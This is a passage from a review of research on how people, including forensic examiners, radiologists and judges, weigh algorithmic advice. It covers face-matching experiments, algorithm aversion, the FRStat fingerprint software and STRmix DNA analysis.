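Correct labels raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while incorrect labels lowered it by 4 to 6. It is uncertain whether incorrect labels affect accuracy more than correct ones, because the people who saw no labels were a different group and the margins of error are wide. The difference between correct and incorrect labels is better established because the same volunteers saw both.

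Howard and colleagues then examined whether labels make people worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones or change how much similarity people require before they say "same". The volunteers' ability to tell the pairs apart hardly changed. On the usual measure, where 0 is chance, it was 1.39 with no label, 1.38 when the label was "different people" and 1.24 when it was "same person", with overlapping margins of error. But volunteers required less similarity after a "same person" label than after a "different people" label. These results are evidence against the idea that labels distract people from the faces. Howard and colleagues say that labels could move answers by a full step in the middle of the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", but the average shift was only 0.39 of a step.

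The labels had the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, even though volunteers were more likely to distrust people's ability to identify faces (18 per cent of those asked about people) than computers' ability (8 per cent of those asked about computers). The effect may therefore have little to do with automation. If it also applies to trained examiners, a verifier who knows a colleague's conclusion would have the same problem as one who has seen the software's.

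### Advice from an accurate algorithm

Unlike the labels in Howard and colleagues' study, which volunteers could have ignored without loss, a good face recognition system gives advice worth following. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with members of the public recruited online. Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84. For the second set, some participants saw the algorithm's answer beside each pair, while a control group continued without help. Half of the pairs in each set showed the same person.

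The researchers based the answers on those of a real system. That system made no errors on these faces, so the researchers inserted some, mostly on the pairs that were hardest for it to classify.

| Algorithm's accuracy | What participants knew about it | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Its accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Its accuracy, and a similarity score for each pair | 76.2% | 86.6% |
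| 92.9% | Its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | That it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | That it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5%, with errors on pairs that people find easy | Its accuracy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, with errors on pairs that people find hard | Its accuracy | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group given an algorithm that was right at least 90 per cent of the time improved, but none of these groups did as well as its algorithm alone. Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was made no significant difference to how much they benefited. The control groups' performance hardly changed.

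Carragher and Hancock measured the effects of correct and incorrect advice separately in their first experiment. Compared with the control group, correct advice raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on same-person pairs and 6 points on different-person pairs. Incorrect advice lowered it by about 10 and 12 points, respectively. The estimates for incorrect advice are rough because they come from only four pairs of faces.

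If these figures hold more generally, an algorithm has to be right more than about 56 per cent of the time for its advice to do more good than harm. This could explain why the algorithm that was right on only 54.8 per cent of pairs did not lower participants' accuracy, even when they had heard that it was right on most pairs. If they followed it as readily as the better algorithms, the gains from its right answers would roughly cancel the losses from its wrong ones. Carragher and Hancock suggest that participants sensed how unreliable it was, but an unchanged average does not show that people can recognise a poor algorithm.

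Correct advice from the algorithm helped most on the face pairs that participants found hardest, perhaps because they relied on it more when unsure or because those pairs left more room for improvement. Participants who were better at matching faces did not benefit noticeably more or less than others. Being good at comparisons may therefore not make someone good at deciding when to accept an algorithm's output, which matters when a laboratory chooses an adjudicator.

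### Too much weight and too little

The 97.6 per cent algorithm was wrong on only two of the 84 pairs, yet participants who saw its binary answers made about 14 errors each on average. Even if they accepted both wrong answers, they must have made about 12 errors by overriding correct ones. By this measure they showed algorithm aversion, whereas Howard and colleagues' volunteers showed automation bias, because they gave weight to labels that deserved none.

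People may have behaved similarly in both studies, moving their answers part of the way towards whatever the output suggested. That was too far when the labels were random and not far enough when the algorithm was nearly always right. Showing that people's answers move towards an algorithm's is not enough to establish whether they rely on it too much. Researchers also need to know how accurate the algorithm is and how accurate people are without it.

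Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better than the algorithm when its mistakes were obvious. In their last experiment, one version of the algorithm made errors only on pairs that people judged with at least 89 per cent accuracy. Participants could have scored 100 per cent by correcting these errors and accepting every other answer, but they scored 82.9 per cent, below the algorithm's 90.5 per cent. They were also less accurate on these easy pairs when they saw the wrong answer than they had been when judging alone.

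This result is bad for any procedure that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. A laboratory can resolve a conflict only if the examiner disagrees with the output, and a wrong output makes her less likely to disagree. When she does disagree with a very accurate algorithm, she is usually the one who is wrong.

Matching the algorithm's accuracy is only a minimum target, because a person and an algorithm that make different errors could in principle do better together than either does alone. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues therefore reanalysed the five experiments and compared participants' results with statistical models of collaboration.

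The results may not transfer directly to forensic laboratories. Participants earned £2.50, had no forensic training and could not answer "inconclusive". A forensic examiner may spend weeks on one comparison. Howard and colleagues also suggest that examiners who understand how an algorithm works might learn to use its output well. The proportion of matching pairs also differs in some settings. At a border, for example, very few travellers carry someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) deals with this situation, in which a person who checks hundreds of genuine matches may stop expecting mismatches.

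People who work with such systems every day still make errors. Carragher and Hancock describe research by White and colleagues in which passport officers and students reviewed lists of eight faces returned by commercial software. Both groups made errors on more than half of the trials, although the officers used such software in their jobs. But passport officers are not forensic examiners, who did considerably better than untrained people on other face tests. Of the experiments described here, only Dror and Wertheim's measured how forensic practitioners responded when researchers changed an algorithm's output.

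### Judging before seeing the output

As a safeguard, researchers most often recommend that examiners record an opinion before they see the output. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could then combine the two results, and Carragher and Hancock also propose combining independent judgements. Stewart and Kukucka would let the examiner see the software's score after recording her decision and revise that decision if she documents the change. None of these studies tested whether the recommended order improves accuracy.

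There is some indirect support for having examiners make their judgements before they see the algorithm's output. When Phillips and colleagues averaged people's independent judgements of faces with an algorithm's, the result was slightly more accurate on one test than the algorithm alone. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, participants saw the output first and did worse than the algorithm alone. However, the studies also differed in other ways. Many of Phillips and colleagues' participants were forensic examiners, and their algorithm was less accurate. Carragher and Hancock's participants were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the best algorithm, which may be too large a gap for averaging to help.

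In an honours thesis, Hua (2023) developed a procedure that tracks how people's decisions change when they use a face recognition system. This measures reliance more directly than comparing average scores, because it can show which answers people changed. To test the safeguard, researchers would have to randomly assign similar examiners to see the output before or after giving an opinion, then compare the accuracy of the final results and the number of changed answers.

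An examiner who judges before seeing the algorithm's output forms her initial opinion independently, but her final result can still be wrong. She could abandon a correct opinion after seeing a wrong output, or commitment bias could stop her from changing a mistaken one.

### Hiding the output or the score

The control groups in these experiments did not see the algorithm's output. In Howard and colleagues' study, people without labels judged 75 per cent of pairs correctly, about the same as those who saw random labels. In Carragher and Hancock's first two experiments, people without help judged about 76 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 84 to 87 per cent for those who saw an accurate algorithm's answers. Although hiding the output protects examiners from bad advice, it also means they can't benefit when the advice is good, so a laboratory that hides an accurate algorithm's output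 from them needs another way to use it, such as a formula or a separate decision-maker.

Hiding only the numerical score might achieve little if the examiner still sees the verdict. Carragher and Hancock compared participants who saw only "same" or "different" with those who also saw a similarity score between 0 and 1. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, even though the score could have helped participants to spot errors. The algorithm's two wrong answers had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, close to its threshold of 0.50.

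The evidence on AFIS scores is also indirect. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, changing the spread of the scores had no significant effect on how often examiners missed the matching print. But examiners always saw scores of some kind, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a laboratory removed them. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores from people who review facial recognition searches, but their study had no group that saw the candidates without scores.

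### Shuffling the candidates

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend putting candidates in random order, as others have proposed for AFIS. Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, the closest test of this, found that scrambling the candidates raised the odds that an examiner would miss the matching print by about 47 per cent. If there were equal numbers of scrambled and unscrambled lists, examiners missed the match in roughly 28 per cent of scrambled lists and 21 per cent of unscrambled ones. In the third experiment, scrambling had no significant effect on misses.

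However, the researchers did not tell the examiners that they had scrambled the lists, and they left scores beside the candidates. A matching print could therefore appear near the bottom with a low score, which gave an examiner who trusted the ranking a reason to pass over it quickly. The experiment shows that misleading examiners with a false ranking can do harm, but it provides little evidence about the proposed safeguard, which would openly remove the ranking.

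Dror and Wertheim do not recommend shuffling the list. They point out that when an AFIS search finds the right person, that person is usually at the top. An examiner who knows the ranking can spend most of her time on the likeliest candidate, but with a shuffled list she has to give all 20 the same attention or risk missing the match. In a fair test, researchers would tell examiners that the order was random, remove the scores, and compare their time, misses and false identifications with those of examiners who used the normal list.

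To help laboratories measure errors in their own casework, Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. If an examiner identified one of these people, the laboratory would know that the identification was wrong. The added faces would have to resemble the person in the image, or examiners would reject them too easily. The laboratory would still not learn how often its examiners missed a true match.

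## Evidence from medicine, the courts and forecasting

Few experiments have tested how working forensic examiners respond to an algorithm's output. Research on doctors, judges and forecasters goes back much further. They also have to decide when to accept or overrule an algorithm, but their work differs from an examiner's in ways that limit how far the findings apply.

### Formulas against professional judgement

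In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared people with statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas outperformed the people, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

Later reviews drew on far more studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour. They found mechanical prediction, which applies a fixed procedure such as an equation, about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information informally. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians were clearly better in no more than 5 per cent, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus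 Statistical Prediction*, so the two methods performed about equally well in roughly half the studies or more.

These reviews compare ways of combining information that someone has already collected. A fingerprint examiner also has to find the information, by deciding which marks are ridges and which are smudges, and a formula cannot use a feature that nobody has measured. The reviews therefore give stronger support for using a formula to combine an examiner's rating with an algorithm's likelihood ratio (LR) than for removing the examiner.

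### Confidence before and after an error

Dietvorst and colleagues studied why people so often reject formulas that predict better than they do. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how past business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the true results for 15 students, alongside their own predictions, the model's or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

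The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for people's. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. People did not rely on themselves significantly less after seeing their own larger errors.

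In another study, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. They seemed more willing to choose the model than people choosing between it and their own predictions, but again less willing after they had seen it err. When a procedure gives the decision to someone who has not compared the prints, that adjudicator has no opinion of her own to defend, but she may still judge the program more harshly for a known error than she would a colleague.

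Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, appear to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved, on average, 45 per cent of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30 per cent for those told it came from people.

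The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The control groups in the earlier studies had not seen mistakes either, and they preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to begin with some trust in an algorithm and lose it when they see errors. They also favour their own judgement over other people's. When Logg and colleagues reused one of Dietvorst and colleagues' tasks without showing participants any results, 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another person, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves.

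People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. The advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Such accurate advice deserved much more than the 45 per cent weighting it received, so by that standard even the participants who favoured the algorithm showed algorithm aversion.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in United States national security. Both groups made the weight estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again relied more on the algorithm's advice than on human advice. The professionals relied little on either, and Logg and colleagues report that this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

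The accuracy result is weak because it depends on three events, and for one of them the advice had given the actual outcome a probability of only 12 per cent. But the professionals were in a similar position to an examiner, because they had relevant experience and had already formed an opinion. Their behaviour also suggests that an examiner who ignores the software may distrust advice in general, rather than software in particular, in which case a second examiner would find her just as hard to persuade.

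Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A laboratory could therefore let examiners adjust a likelihood ratio within fixed limits, but greater acceptance of the algorithm would not justify the adjustments if they made the results worse.

### When a person and an algorithm do better together

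Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined the accuracy and quality of the final result. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. These yielded 370 comparisons. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value means the combination did worse.

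| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choices from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the algorithm | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
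| The same, where the algorithm was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Algorithms usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A trial that only compares examiners with and without software could therefore show a clear benefit even if the software would have done better by itself. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, described in Knowable Magazine, found that doctors detect more polyps during colonoscopies with an algorithm's help. That finding compares assisted doctors with unassisted ones, not with the algorithm alone.

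Forensic comparison is a decision task, because examiners choose from a fixed set of options: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. Combinations of people and algorithms did worst on tasks of this kind, but the relative skill of the people and the algorithm made a larger difference than the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research group that used the same design and an equally accurate algorithm for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the algorithm 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the algorithm again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

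Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Another possible explanation is that people lose more by overruling a good algorithm than a mediocre one. Carragher and Hancock's face-matching volunteers fit the pattern in the table, but the better volunteers did not gain noticeably more from the algorithm, which counts against Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation.

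Showing people an explanation or the algorithm's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant. The results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one laboratory. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input. The findings therefore provide little evidence about formulas that combine two independent judgements, such as the averages that Phillips and colleagues tested on faces.

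### Radiologists and a more accurate algorithm

Like forensic examiners, radiologists are trained to interpret images and often have no definitive test to check their answers against. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone or with an algorithm's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some judged the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

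The researchers compared every answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the algorithm was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the algorithm's by 18 per cent, but did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' combined opinion.

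The average did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The algorithm's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In the model that best fitted the data, the relationship was roughly:

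log odds with the algorithm = 0.88 × log odds from own reading + 0.26 × log LR of the algorithm's prediction

A laboratory could use a similar regression to combine an examiner's LR with an algorithm's, but the weights here describe what people did, not what they should have done. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction with an LR of 19 would multiply a radiologist's odds by only about 2.1.

If the radiologists had only given the algorithm's prediction too little weight, it would still have helped them slightly. The harm came from treating the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although they and the algorithm were looking at the same X-ray. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and the algorithm gives one patient a 30 per cent probability of having it. Taken alone, the prediction makes the condition more likely. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious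 shadow might expect a higher figure if the patient were ill, so the prediction could be a reason to lower her estimate slightly. If she ignores the overlap, she raises it instead. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the algorithm gave probabilities between 20 and 60 per cent, although the researchers' calculations showed that they should have lowered them.

A fingerprint examiner could make the same mistake with the LR of 400 in the window case. That LR supports the suspect being the source, but if marks she finds convincing usually produce far higher LRs, it should make her less sure.

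Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the algorithm alone, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. Hospitals could also use a formula to combine the two judgements. A regression that combined radiologists' unaided estimates with the algorithm's had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the algorithm alone. This improvement is modest, and it may be slightly overstated if the researchers fitted and assessed the formula on the same cases.

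Of the radiologists, 48 per cent improved with the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues cite further work which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. People with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A laboratory choosing an adjudicator might therefore learn more by asking candidates to estimate their own error rates, and checking those estimates, than by counting their years of service.

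The five specialists can all be wrong, and an algorithm that was right in such a case would get a lower score. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other standards, including one limited to clear cases, and got similar results. Forensic researchers can avoid this problem by making samples whose source they know, for example by firing the same pistol twice or taking two prints from one finger.

### Overrides by judges and hotline staff

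Overrides are harder to evaluate in real work, because the decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed quasi-experimental methods for this situation and applied them to bail decisions. Such methods rely on variation that arises without a planned trial, such as differences between judges who hear similar cases. The bail decisions were made in one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The city's algorithm gave each defendant a risk score for misconduct before trial and a recommendation about release, which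 the judge could reject.

Angelova and colleagues report that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Banning all overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best. However, accuracy here depends on whether defendants went on to commit misconduct, so a judge who departed from the recommendation for another legitimate reason could look inaccurate.

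A forensic laboratory would struggle to identify the best 10 per cent of its examiners from casework. It would have to test them on pairs for which the correct answer is known, including some that the algorithm gets right and some that it gets wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) found more encouraging evidence at a child-maltreatment hotline, where a tool gave call workers a risk score for each report of possible abuse. A fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score, which allowed a natural test of whether people can catch errors. After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but the workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong.

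These workers seem to have done what Carragher and Hancock's volunteers could not. One likely reason is that they had information about the family besides the score, so they could notice when a score looked wrong. The volunteers had only the two photographs that the algorithm had also compared. This fits the view that overrides help most when the person knows a relevant fact that the algorithm did not use.

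Responsibility for mistakes may also influence how people respond to algorithms. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an account of the research, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with judges worrying less about mistakes when they can point to a recommendation, although other explanations are possible.

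If examiners behave the same way, the wording of an output could matter as much as the number. A screen that reads "supports identification" might influence an examiner more than an unlabelled likelihood ratio of 12,000, even when both mean the same thing under the laboratory's threshold.

### How far the findings apply to forensic examiners

The evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 paper uses an X-ray algorithm from 2019, the bail decisions end in March 2020, and Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments end in mid-2023. Algorithms have improved since then, but there is less reason to think people now weigh advice differently. As algorithms improve, more tasks will resemble those in which the algorithm was better alone and involving people reduced accuracy. However, forensic laboratories must validate each program before using it, so some of their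 software may also be several years old.

Dietvorst and colleagues' result applies less to daily casework because forensic examiners lack feedback. Their participants lost confidence in the algorithm because they saw the correct answer after every prediction, whereas an examiner might use a program for years without seeing a confirmed error. Her initial trust could therefore last, as it did among the members of the public who had not seen the algorithm fail. Training and validation exercises, however, do reveal the answers. A laboratory has good reasons to show examiners where its program goes wrong, but doing so may lead them to reject it. Showing them their own errors as well may not help, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw both and still lost confidence in the algorithm.

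The same lack of feedback makes the findings on radiologists more relevant, because examiners cannot learn from casework how much weight to give an algorithm's output or how much of it repeats what they have already seen. Most judges overrode the algorithm badly even though they learn when a defendant they released fails to return. Examiners have even less opportunity to learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

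Studies in which people were poor at the task are less relevant to forensic examiners, who are experts. The business-school predictions in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment were only weakly related to the truth, while the firearms examiners tested by Mattijssen and colleagues were nearly as accurate as the algorithm. Because those accuracies were so close, the split by relative skill does not clearly predict what would happen with cartridge cases. It is more informative about complex DNA mixtures, where analysts can barely calculate the strength of the evidence unaided and overriding the algorithm on intuition is likely to do harm. The results for radiologists and national security staff, who gave algorithms too little weight, are more applicable because examiners are also experts.

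Experts can also contribute different kinds of information. The best reason for keeping a radiologist involved was that she could use the patient's clinical history, which improved her estimates. The nearest equivalent in a criminal case would be the suspect's record or confession, which an examiner should keep out of a comparison. She can properly add a narrower range of information, such as manufacturing marks on a primer or signs that a finger slipped on the glass. The case for letting an expert overrule the algorithm is therefore weaker in forensic work than in medicine, unless she has seen something in the evidence itself that the algorithm missed.

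The effect of high stakes is the least certain. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists extra pay for accuracy, and it made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors did not come from a lack of effort. But the response to a bonus is weak evidence of how people respond to the prospect of a wrongful conviction. The Kentucky findings also give some reason to doubt Swofford and Champod's view that high stakes increase algorithm aversion, because an examiner who follows an approved program may feel safer from blame than one who overrules it.

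A bail judge has to release or detain the defendant, but an examiner who dislikes the algorithm's output can also report an inconclusive result. Pressure to avoid mistakes could therefore increase inconclusive results without producing many open overrides. A laboratory that logged only direct contradictions between its examiners and its software would miss this.

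## Interviews, surveys and casework

A laboratory's rules on when examiners run the software and what they may report afterwards affect what it learns about conflicts between the two. *Development and Implementation of Computational Algorithms in Forensic Fingermark Examination* (Swofford, 2022) gives the fullest account of one laboratory's choices. Swofford developed FRStat, a program that measures the strength of a fingerprint comparison, and headed the fingerprint branch of the US Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory, which introduced the program in 2017. His thesis explains the reasoning behind each rule, but it is an insider's account and contains few numbers.

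### What FRStat computes

The examiner marks 5 to 15 points where ridges end, split or form dots, on both the fingermark and the suspect's print. FRStat measures how closely the two sets of points agree in position and angle, and gives one similarity score. It then compares that score with two reference sets, one of same-source pairs and one of different-source pairs, and divides the share of same-source pairs that score lower by the share of different-source pairs that score higher. If 40 per cent of same-source pairs scored lower and 0.1 per cent of different-source pairs scored higher, the ratio would be 400. The program reports the lower end of a 99 per cent confidence interval to allow for imprecise marking.

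This ratio resembles a likelihood ratio (LR) but is calculated differently. An LR compares how common a given score is among same-source and different-source pairs, whereas FRStat compares the share of same-source scores below it with the share of different-source scores above it. If scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for different-source pairs and 3 for same-source pairs, a score of 4 has an LR of about 1,800, but FRStat's method would give about 27,000. A score of 1 has an LR of 0.22, and FRStat's method would give 0.14. In this example, FRStat's ratio overstates the evidence both for and against a common source.

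Swofford calls FRStat's results conservative because it ignores the overall pattern of the print, the number of ridges between points and other details that examiners use. The results are conservative in the information they use, but the form of the ratio can raise the figure, and the output doesn't show which effect is larger in a given case.

### When FRStat did not support the examiner

The laboratory stopped reporting "identification" in 2015 and spent about two years teaching its examiners probability and statistics. In January 2017 it began using FRStat as an optional check (Level 1 in the scheme described earlier), and in March it made the check compulsory (Level 2). It also printed the program's figure in its reports, which is not part of Level 2.

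Examiners ran FRStat after forming their own opinions. The first examiner recorded her opinion, a second verified it independently, and the two settled any disagreement. The first examiner then ran the program, using her own markings, only if both favoured a common source. Swofford gives two main reasons for this procedure. If a court excluded FRStat, the laboratory could fall back on opinions that the program had not influenced. Running it on every comparison would also have meant marking features on prints that plainly differed, which examiners did not normally do.

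Many examiners wanted to correct their markings after seeing a low result. They were used to marking only enough features to illustrate an opinion, which lowered their FRStat results. The laboratory refused to allow corrections, because nobody could tell whether a new feature was in the mark or whether the examiner had found it because she expected to. A feature counted only if she had marked it with medium or high confidence before seeing the suspect's print, and had then marked it in the same place during the comparison.

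The thesis sets out a simplified version of what happened next.

| FRStat's ratio | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | "Association" |
| Between 1 and 10 | "Limited Association", unless an independent examination justified entering more features and the new ratio reached 10 |
| Below 1 | The quality assurance lead reviewed the case. If the markings were faulty or the images unsuitable, the laboratory corrected the fault and reran the program or reported "Association—Lacking Statistical Support". Otherwise it reported "inconclusive" |
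| Program could not run, for example because the mark had fewer than five features | "Association", with a note that no statistical support was available |

Examiners had feared that the software's output would override or hide their opinions. The laboratory responded by separating the examiner's opinion from the laboratory's reported conclusion. The opinion stayed in the case file whatever the software produced. Swofford says the examiners came to accept this as fair. But his sample wording for reports gives only the ratio and a technical note, so a lawyer would need the case file to learn that two examiners had held a firmer view.

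Oddly, the rules could also give a stronger label to a comparison the laboratory had been unable to test than to one it had tested. A mark with four usable features could produce an "Association", while a mark with nine features and a ratio of 8 could produce only a "Limited Association". The accompanying note reduces the risk of misunderstanding if the reader sees it.

Swofford describes conflicts as rare but does not count them. During the trial period, most arose because examiners had marked too few features or marked them imprecisely, and these became much less common as examiners grew used to FRStat. This could mean that FRStat was getting better data, or that examiners had learned to mark more generously, although they had to mark the features before seeing the suspect's print. The low threshold is another reason to expect few conflicts, because any ratio of at least 10 counted as support.

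Texas Public Radio (2018) reported that the laboratory had used FRStat in 400 cases by August 2018 and that examiners were surprised by how weak some of the results were. Salyards, Carriquiry and Swofford (2023) note in *Statistical Interpretation and Reporting of Fingerprint Evidence* that the program was later released to the public free of charge. The best sign of continued use is *FRStat* (Koertner, 2025), a talk by an examiner at the Army laboratory on the program's "implementation and utilization". The talk suggests that the laboratory was still using the program in April 2025, but it does not establish that examiners use it today or that the 2017 rules still apply.

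### FRStat in court

The first trial with FRStat evidence was *United States v. Burgo-Castro*, a 2018 court-martial on drug charges in Arizona. Neither side challenged the FRStat figure.

In the second, harder case, a Texas jury convicted Areli Escobar in 2011 of murdering Bianca Maldonado, partly because of a fingermark on a lotion bottle near her body. The fingerprint examiner had excluded Escobar as its source in 2009. As the trial began, a prosecutor asked her to compare the mark with the prints of the victim's mother and sister. She looked at Escobar's prints again and identified him, explaining that she had missed a clue to the mark's orientation.

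In 2017 Escobar argued that science no longer supported a flat statement that two prints matched, and cited the Army laboratory's decision to stop making such statements. The prosecution responded by hiring Swofford. He concluded that the prints were associated, a second examiner agreed without knowing his result, and FRStat returned a ratio of about 150,000.

Escobar's lawyers then challenged the program. Their expert, Cedric Neumann, objected that it did not account for how rare the features were and that the report described the ratio in words suited to an LR. The prosecution replied that FRStat was Escobar's own science, but declined to claim that it met the court's standard for expert evidence. The court heard both experts in 2019 and upheld the fingerprint evidence in December 2020 without ruling on FRStat.

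Swofford accepts part of Neumann's criticism. He now recommends that reports describe the ratio as a quality check and state that it does not measure the weight of the evidence. This is a large concession, because the laboratory told readers that the observed agreement was a given number of times more probable if one person had made both prints. An adjudicator can use a score with a tested threshold to decide which cases need review, but a juror who multiplies her odds by a ratio of 150,000 is wrongly treating it as the weight of the evidence.

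The ratio also could not show whether the original examiner had been biased, as Escobar claimed, because FRStat measured the features that Swofford marked in 2018, not her reasons for changing her mind in 2011. The main issue in the later appeals was faulty DNA evidence. The US Supreme Court told the Texas court to reconsider the case (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court tells Texas to reconsider executing man*, 2023) but declined to intervene a second time in March 2025 (Death Penalty Information Center, *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Review in Texas Faulty DNA Evidence Case*).

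### Analysts who work with STRmix

Fingerprint examiners at the Army laboratory could finish a comparison without FRStat, but DNA analysts often can't do without their software, so their disagreements with it look different. In *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?*, Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023), sociologists at Columbia University, interviewed ten analysts at a large city laboratory about STRmix, the program it used for DNA mixtures. They held the interviews by video in 2020 and typed what they heard because the laboratory did not let them record. They also read ten court opinions on DNA software from 2015 to 2022 and interviewed one defence lawyer.

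The analysts repeatedly called STRmix "just a tool" and compared it to a calculator. One insisted that a result was what the analyst says, not what STRmix says. Yet they also described using its output to settle disputes with colleagues. One explained that "someone can't get offended when you disagree because STRmix said it".

If two analysts disagree about a calculation, it makes sense to run it. But they may disagree about one of its inputs, such as the number of contributors. The output then depends on one side's assumption, and a colleague who defers to it may think it is neutral.

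Analysts described results from the program that looked plainly wrong to them, such as a failure to pick out the main contributor to a two-person mixture. They responded by running the program again, giving it more time, copying more of the DNA, or reconsidering the number of contributors, rather than reporting their own reading. One analyst consulted a supervisor and the manual, then changed the program's starting assumption from equal shares to 90 per cent and 10 per cent, after which it found the main contributor.

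They did this because they could not otherwise report the comparison. A senior analyst said that FBI guidelines had changed around 2012 and that the laboratory now had to call a mixture inconclusive if the comparison had no statistical backing. So an analyst who overrides STRmix does it by changing the inputs, and the final report shows the analyst and the program in agreement.

Some of these corrections are surely sound, because a program that searches through possible explanations can fail to settle on one, and more time or a better starting point may fix that. But if analysts rerun only the results that surprise them, and accept the first result that doesn't, the final output will confirm their expectations more often than it should. The safeguards suggested for cartridge cases would suit reruns too. Analysts would set the grounds for rerunning an analysis in advance and keep every output.

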